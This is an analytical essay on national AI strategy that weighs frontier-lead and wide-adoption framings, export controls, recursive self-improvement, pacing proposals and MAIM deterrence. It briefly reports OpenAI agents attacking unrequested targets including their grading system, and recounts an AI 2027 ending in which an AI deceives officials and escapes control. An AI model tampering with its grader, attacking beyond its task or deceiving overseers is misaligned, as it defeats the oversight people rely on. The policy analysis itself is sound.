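# Frontier Lead or Wide Adoption: Two Framings of National AI Strategy

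## The question and the terms it is argued in

National AI strategy is the set of policies by which a government tries to make its country richer, safer or more powerful through artificial intelligence (AI). Governments disagree about where such power comes from, and this shows in what they choose to work on. A government whose rival is also building advanced AI can try to keep the best computer chips out of the rival's hands, which means writing rules, persuading allies to adopt them and chasing smugglers. Or it can try to get its own hospitals, factories and ministries to use AI, which means training staff, buying software and reorganizing long-established ways of working. It can do some of both, but money, officials and the patience of allies are limited, and progress on one can set back the other.

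Kyle Chan (2026) presented a version of this choice to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chan said that American restrictions on chip sales had slowed Chinese AI companies, which struggle to get enough computing power, but had also pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips. Chan also said that China's main AI programs aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chan would keep the restrictions and put most of the effort into strengthening AI at home, with more electricity for data centers, more American models that anyone can download, and computing power for university researchers.

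In the lead-centric framing, national power from AI depends mainly on being ahead in the most advanced systems, while in the diffusion-centric framing it depends mainly on how widely and how well a country uses AI. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues for diffusion, describes Washington's security circles as training for a sprint when the race ahead is a marathon.

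Both framings are ideal types that help to sort arguments, and hardly any government holds either in full. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance its goal. Yet in a passage that Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the rewards go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which includes users and standards as well as inventions. China also mixes the two framings, starting from adoption. According to Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, it promotes cheap models that other countries can download and run while still investing in AI innovation. Chan likens its drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project.

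Most countries face a narrower choice. They make no advanced chips that they could withhold and train no leading models, so they choose whose AI to use and what to use it for. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that for African developers, choosing a model is a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

A framing also affects how people interpret a fact. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that the American firm Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that American official texts treated those chips as a leak in a chokepoint and a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media treated them as proof that a blockade had failed.

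### From chips to changed work

Chips are used to train a model, the model is built into a product, and the product changes how a hospital or ministry works. In the two framings, national power comes from different stages of this process.

The chips are mostly processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Thousands of them, wired together in data centers with the electricity to run them, supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Few companies can design or make the best ones. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) reports that a single company holds roughly 80 percent of the world market for these chips, known as AI accelerators. Because so few companies supply them, the chips are a convenient target for export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022, the United States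 began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them.

To train an AI model, a developer uses chips to run a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text, images and other data well. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a file of these numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a country's frontier lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually stated in months.

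Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes these from fully open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can study or rebuild them. The choice between closed and open weights matters for policy because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. It also matters because a country with no frontier developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, if it has the compute.

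A model has to be built into a product before a nurse or a tax inspector can use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. The step between the two can go badly wrong. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in its training had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

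The next step is adoption, a person's or organization's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread and deepening of that use through a society, and the deepening can lag far behind the spread. According to a survey cited in the same essay, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, in August 2024, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

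People who hold the lead-centric framing see the model, in the middle of this path, as the source of power, and they want to guard the chips because access to them determines who can train one. They also see ways around the slow final stages. A developer can use a very capable model to speed up the research that produces the next, more capable one. This is called recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to end in superintelligence, AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government could also give a frontier model to its armed forces or spies without waiting for factories to reorganize.

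People who hold the diffusion-centric framing think a country gains power from AI by adopting it widely. They regard a model as an input that several countries can build, buy or download. They think countries differ more in diffusion capacity, which is the ability to spread a technology through the economy, given a country's skills, institutions and infrastructure. Their argument relies on classifying AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and finds uses in most industries. In an interview with EIG (2024), an American think tank, Ding counted electricity and AI as such technologies but not electric vehicles, which are very important but have only one real use, transportation. Electricity is also the favorite example of delay, since its full benefits took decades to arrive.

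The word "diffusion" causes some confusion in this debate. In the diffusion-centric framing, it means the spread of AI use. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, of January 2025, was a set of controls on where advanced chips and model weights could go. Arbel and Tokson use "knowledge diffusion" to mean know-how leaking from one developer to another.

### Three empirical questions

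Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people who put frontier innovation first tend to assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The two framings differ on three assumptions that can be examined with evidence: how long a frontier lead lasts and whether it grows, how fast AI capability becomes economic output, and whether a short lead can be decisive.

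A lead shrinks when followers can copy the leader. They read published research, hire people away, steal model weights, or train their own model on a better one's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, but Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Leads in some other technologies, such as the most advanced machines for printing chips, have lasted for decades because they rest on heavy investment and on skills that nobody has fully written down. This contrast is a large part of why lead-centric policy concentrates on chips. A lead grows if each round of recursive self-improvement yields more than the last, but if the returns diminish, followers who enter the same cycle later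 will narrow the gap. Even a lead that stays at six months widens in capability whenever progress speeds up.

How fast AI capability becomes output depends on what follows a model's development, including testing, redesign, retraining and law. The *Normal Technology* essay estimates that this process will take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies. It also sets out, and rejects, the opposing argument that a sufficiently general system would take over a wide range of tasks at once, with little need for a separate product for each.

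These two questions belong together because the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts compared with the time needed to make use of it. Suppose country A has a new kind of model six months before country B and needs ten years to adopt it across its economy. If B also needs ten years, it finishes six months after A. If B needs only eight, it finishes a year and a half before A, and A's head start has made little difference. But if A needs only six months, it has the full benefit on the day B begins. These figures are invented, and they assume that B gets an equivalent model after six months. If the lead keeps growing, B will still be adopting last year's model when A has moved on to a much stronger one.

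Military and intelligence uses may not have to wait for AI to spread through the economy, so the third question is somewhat separate. A decisive strategic advantage is a margin of power large enough that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critical account, describes a prevailing belief in Washington that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any economically valuable task, will gain such an advantage. Sullivan and Feldman allow that even a narrow lead could prove decisive if progress continues to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson reply that a temporary advantage becomes lasting only if its holder uses it to disable the rival permanently, by conquest, by destroying its capacity for AI research or by a credible threat of annihilation. They doubt that even radically advanced AI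 could neutralize a nuclear deterrent, much of which is not connected to any network. The value of a short lead therefore depends on what the leader could do in a few months and what it would be willing to do. A government that believes a few months are enough might still put the lead first, even if it accepts that rivals catch up quickly and factories change slowly.

The answers affect who holds power as well as how much value AI creates. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it. Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself. Rapid self-improvement would also concentrate power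 within the leading country, in the few companies that own the models, the state that commands those companies, or both. If AI capabilities were easy to copy, power would be less concentrated, but criminals could copy them too. Policy would then have to rely less on nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain a powerful capability, and more on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Wide use does not spread power by itself. If a country's ministries all run on one foreign company's model, for example, that company can cut the country off in a dispute over taxes.

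### The position in late 2026

American companies have the strongest public models. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of an index that scores models on a common scale over time. China is the only other country near the frontier, and its Moonshot AI makes the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka places Kimi about three months behind the best American models available to the public, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts Chinese labs six to nine months behind American ones. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, which no public index can rank.

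OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that about 18 percent of the world's working-age people used AI from any provider in the first quarter of the year. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70 percent. The United States ranked 21st, at 31 percent.

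## The case that the country ahead at the frontier gains decisive power

Proponents of the lead-centric framing would much rather keep America first in models than raise its lower rank in adoption, because they expect a lead in models to grow until no other country can resist the leader. They argue that more compute gives a country better models, that better models take over AI research, that automated research widens the lead, and that the wider lead becomes military and economic dominance. Each step rests on a separate premise, so a critic can accept the early steps and still reject the last.

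Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known early version of this argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows the same logic month by month, partly as a warning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has returned to the argument in a series of essays since October 2024. He is not a disinterested party, since Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

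### From chips to dominance

The step from compute to better models assumes that performance keeps rising with computing power and that better algorithms cannot make up for a shortage of chips. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its developer adds computing power. DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample to the second assumption, because it did well with weakened chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper built around two scenarios for that year, argues in response that developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the side with more chips also finds more algorithms. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

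Anthropic estimates the American lead at only "several months" or more, which is small given the American advantage in chips. It blames smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, and distillation of American models. That may be right, but then the lead depends on stopping these practices as well as on having better chips.

The next step, from better models to automated research, assumes that AI can do most of what AI researchers do and that the remaining work does not become a bottleneck. Once a model can do a researcher's job, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. Aschenbrenner thought this could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A *Summary of Situational Awareness* predicts AI able to do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called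 OpenBrain first uses AI to make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and within about a year and a half the speedup reaches about 50 times.

Part of this has begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that AI could not yet sustain a chain in which each model builds the next without people.

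Faster research widens a national lead only if its benefits stay mostly with the leader and returns do not diminish quickly. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with very powerful AI. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but that AI's ability to improve AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Anthropic's 2026 paper is much less cautious, stating that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead.

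The last step assumes that a country can turn better AI into force and wealth before its rivals catch up or find a defense. Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He compared a lead of a few years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition used better sensors and guided weapons to destroy a large army with few losses of its own.

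Amodei's argument starts from the number of workers AI could supply. In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and described "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". In the June 2026 essay, he gave this country a population of 100 million and assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, among other tasks. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

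Anthropic also argues that a government controlling a model with a new skill in targeting, coordinating drones or finding software flaws could put it to military use "in weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic says, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

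Much of the argument's urgency comes from fear of permanent dictatorship. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Anthropic worries that AI will remove this limit. Amodei therefore thinks it matters which kind of government is ahead, as well as by how much.

### Illustration: the value of a six-month lead

Simple arithmetic explains why people who accept these steps care about a lead of a few months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computing doubles effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and a follower is *L* years behind, the leader's effective compute is the follower's multiplied by *g* to the power *L*.

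Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the rate Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024. A leader six months ahead then has about 3 times the follower's effective compute (10^0.5). If AI research makes the pace ten times faster, the same six months equals five years of growth at the old pace, and the leader has 100,000 times as much (10^5). If Amodei's three years between Marines and swordsmen are years at something like the old pace, the leader would cover them in less than four months.

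The result depends heavily on what the illustration assumes:

- The faster pace lasts at least six months. Three months after the leader speeds up, the gap is about 560.
- Research does not run short of chips or of ideas. Factories would not make chips ten times faster, so better algorithms would have to provide nearly all the growth. Even Aschenbrenner expected only about a factor of 100,000 from algorithms in a whole year, which would make the gap after six months several hundred.
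- The follower stays six months behind. If theft or distillation cuts the lag to one month, the gap falls to about 7.
- Effective compute is a fair measure of power. A model with 100,000 times as much behind it is not 100,000 times as capable, and the sum leaves out what an army could do with it.

### What follows for policy

The most common prescription is to deny rivals chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on AI's benefits, had already made chip denial part of a wider plan. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even if only temporarily, by securing its own supply of chips, scaling up quickly and delaying its adversaries. It would then use military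 superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. In his similar 2026 version, members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely but withhold them from outsiders, and the coalition admits any country that meets its standards.

Denying a rival chips achieves little if it can steal a trained model's weights. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that American labs were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter", and wanted security that could withstand a foreign state. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain in early 2027 and wipe out much of the company's lead. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale distillation through fake accounts is illegal.

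A country that wants to stay ahead also has to build infrastructure. Aschenbrenner expected an industrial mobilization that would raise American electricity production by tens of percent. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked the Pentagon to give the AI industry's supplies its highest priority rating, which would have suppliers fill those orders before others.

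The Commission and Aschenbrenner went furthest in calling for a centralized project. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start one by 2027 or 2028, since "no startup can handle superintelligence". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review, finds his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. It notes that Washington has loosened export controls and made commercial deals where he expected tighter security. Amodei wants governments and companies to check each other, rather than a state takeover, because he thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either.

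### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, because that pace was accelerating and because a group of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the system that graded them. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also asked the US government to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

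These positions are compatible if the country ahead can use its lead to slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the key condition that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace. After a year the two sides are level, and the Americans have gained six months for safety work. If Chinese companies rely on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

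A country that slows down gives up some of its lead, however. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, but the present lead is shorter than that. Anthropic's May paper had already set a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead, to be reached by closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. A slowdown would therefore depend on denying chips to rivals. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise recommends extending the American lead, to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. Anthropic also argues that in a close race companies skip safety measures and governments hesitate to require them.

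The argument is also in tension with a rule Amodei proposes in Part 2, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The rule would slow the process that is supposed to turn a short lead into a lasting one. If the United States adopted it, the country would have to rely more on its advantage in chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

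Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, accepts most of the argument but thinks Amodei has the order wrong. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other means of restraining China. Both want to avoid a reckless race, and they differ mainly on how long the safety work will take. A protected lead could provide enough time if the work takes a year, but only an agreement could if it takes ten.

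### Whether a decisive prize makes racing self-defeating

Soon after the Commission made its recommendation, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used its premises to argue against it in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the side that expects to win.

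One danger is war, because a state that sees its rival approaching an unbeatable weapon has a strong reason to attack while it still can. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also names Taiwan as a place where winner-takes-all thinking could lead to conflict. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the same fear and tries to use it as a deterrent.

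Racing also raises the chance that nobody controls the result, since each side has reason to skip precautions. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, American officials see signs that their AI is deceiving them, continue because China is only months behind, and permanently lose control of it.

The remaining danger is domestic, because whoever directs a project that could overpower any foreign army could also overpower courts, legislatures and voters. A centralized project makes this worse by putting the most capable AI under one chain of command and, for security, hiding it from most of the people who might object. In the gentler ending of *AI 2027*, humans keep control of superintelligence, but that control rests with a small committee of officials and executives.

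Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He would ban such weapons from domestic use, have courts as well as commanders oversee them, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. These limits are sensible for a government that respects its laws, but it is less clear that they would restrain one whose AI had already made it impossible to resist.

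On war and loss of control, he replies that the alternative is worse, because a democracy that holds back alone lets a dictatorship win the race. Katzke and Futerman answer that this misreads the two countries' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In what they call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear. If losing control is likely and would be fatal to everyone, the trust dilemma fits better, and the remedy is to give each side proof of what the other is doing. That proof is hard to provide. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, write that the science of verification is "nascent" and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

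### How a better model becomes domination

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the final step "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in scientific discovery, cyberattack, cyberdefense, robotics and factory use. He argues that what matters is a specific difference that changes what one side can do to the other, such as an ability to attack weapons systems in ways the other side can neither detect nor repair. A higher benchmark score also does not supply the minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units that a drone army needs.

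Anthropic concedes that the contest has no finish line and that China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them faster and more widely. It still ranks model capability first, because better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and so improve factories too. But Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes limits on intelligence that count against a quick result. Experiments and building hardware take time, and people and laws can slow progress. The claim that a lead brings an advantage within weeks is most plausible for cyberattacks, which need little new hardware. Cyberattacks alone fall far short of dominance, though, and the uses that would come closer to it need far more than software.

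Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases: Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate democracies. But the same two possibilities apply to American projects, which is why Katzke and Futerman think winning would not make the winner safe.

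### Beijing's response

Chinese officials reacted to the September essay within days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the chief executive's blog post proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering". In the state-run *Global Times*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. The researcher Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop both want to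 contain China.

Xiang's objection is serious, even though state media have their own reasons to say this. Amodei's plan ends in an agreement with China, but its earlier steps give China reason to think the agreement would make it permanently the weaker party. Anthropic replies that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that pressure is useful but argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. He would use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides.

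Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as its companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. There has already been some movement. In September, the White House took steps, which Part 2 welcomes, toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

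## Deterring a rival from reaching superintelligence first

Advocates of the lead-centric case explain in detail how a country could win, but they say less about what its rivals would do in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts with how those rivals would respond. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They accept that the only country with superintelligence might dominate all the others, and they conclude that no great power would let a rival get that far.

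A rival would have reason to intervene whether it expected the leader to keep control of its superintelligence or lose it. A leader that kept control might use the AI to locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to build a working missile shield, and so escape nuclear deterrence. If the leader lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including countries that had taken no part in the race.

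Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. They think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, but that officials who feared defeat might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

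This is why they oppose the Manhattan Project for AI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Satellites could easily spot such a project, and China would have strong reason to attack it before it was finished. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

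### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Their own strategy has three parts. The first, deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), applies to great powers. The second, nonproliferation, applies to terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not restrain. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and inspecting data centers to confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down in a country where it wasn't authorized. AI companies would guard their models' weights against theft and build safeguards against misuse into the models.

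This argument assumes that attackers benefit more than defenders when dangerous capabilities spread. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water companies can leave known software flaws unpatched for years, because their systems have to keep running or the supplier has gone out of business. Someone who puts resilience first would see this as a reason to fund repairs.

The strategy comes closest to the diffusion-centric framing on competitiveness. The executive summary calls successful adoption of AI "a determining factor in national strength", and the recommendations include AI-enabled weapons, laws for AI agents and help for societies that automation disrupts. But the strategy also emphasizes chips. The authors expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI, so they want the United States to make advanced chips at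 home in case it loses its supply from Taiwan.

### How the threat would work

Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would first need to know whether a data center was running a recursion or answering customers' questions. They would rely on spies at the start, but governments might later accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility's code and report only whether it complied, so that no foreign official saw its secrets.

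States threaten increasingly serious actions, starting with spying and escalating to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. The authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They find the threat credible because rivals would be acting to survive and the data centers they would target are exposed. Frontier AI needs enormous data centers, which are hard to hide and, above ground, impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or disloyal employees could still sabotage it. One sufficiently alarmed rival is enough to stop a project. They therefore call MAIM the default state of affairs, which needs no treaty.

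*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures to maintain the standoff, most of them drawn from the Cold War. Governments would tell each other how they understood the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities and refrain from fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They would also improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they would not have to use missiles. The paper presents the standoff as a way to buy time for verification, not as an arrangement that should last for decades.

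Keeping AI projects vulnerable to rivals can be at odds with protecting them from thieves. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favor MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and would not need to resort to missiles. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to have that highest level of security.

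### When a state would act

A state has reason to act against a rival's project if its expected loss from the rival's success exceeds the expected cost of acting and of escalation:

*p* × *L* > *C* + *e* × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the project succeeds if nobody interferes, *L* is the loss to the state if the project succeeds, *C* is the direct loss from acting, *e* is the probability that acting starts a war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

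Suppose a state is deciding whether to sabotage the leader's superintelligence project, which has a 40 percent chance of success. The project's success and a major war would each be a loss of 100 for the state, and sabotage itself would add a loss of 5. The expected loss from doing nothing is 40. If sabotage carries a 20 percent risk of war, its expected loss is 25, so the state acts. Now suppose the leader promises severe retaliation and the state believes it, raising the risk of war to 50 percent. The expected loss from sabotage is now 55, so the state holds back and the leader can ignore its threats. The state's threat of sabotage stops being credible when the risk of war reaches 35 percent. These invented figures assume that sabotage always works. If it worked half the time, it would avert an expected loss of only 20, and the state would hold back even at a 20 percent risk of war.

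Deterrence requires not only that rivals be willing to attack but also that the leader prefer stopping to being stopped. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that it would. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes their commentary, which argues that a country that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. If so, the leader might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that continuing has further disadvantages. The leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, confirm its rivals' suspicions and invite harsher measures. This is a reasonable reply, but it works only if the rivals are willing to escalate, which brings back the risk of war.

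### Objections and replies

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that deterrence works. The same guesses imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, leading to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

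Several critics object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a country can automate its research and enlarge its data centers gradually, so no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without people would plainly justify action, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would trigger one, and nobody has yet brought down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, while an outsider would struggle to tell when AI began building its successors alone. Amodei says it already helps to build them but cannot yet do so without people.

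Deterrence also depends on whether states can see what their rivals are doing. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Rehman and his colleagues fear that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it could, but say the race to superintelligence would tempt states to strike early with or without a theory of deterrence. They are right that MAIM did not create this temptation, but a regime that depends on threats of sabotage needs good intelligence more than most, and inspections that could provide it do not yet exist.

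Compute may also become harder to target. The leader could move to fortified underground sites or spread a training run across many data centers. Proponents of deterrence reply that this would be so slow and expensive that rivals could catch up. That is persuasive for the next few years, but better algorithms reduce the computing power a given model needs, which makes the target smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee AI development becoming less centralized, and would then rely on inspections.

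The danger of escalation seems to me the hardest to answer, so it deserves a look at the precedents.

The best-known sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did. Delaney adds that AI data centers are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack might look worse than the attacker intended. Defenders of MAIM answer that states would begin with small steps, which leave time to negotiate. Small steps help only if both sides interpret them the same way, and a state that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary malfunction won't know it is being warned.

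Finally, critics say the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, which requires weapons that survive the attack and knowledge of who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither, because states act before the rival succeeds, and that the comparison was only a teaching aid. This answers the objection but makes MAIM somewhat less reassuring than the nuclear precedent, because a state that has to act before a rival's breakthrough is under pressure to move early, whereas one that can always retaliate can wait.

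### Premises the diffusion-centric side rejects

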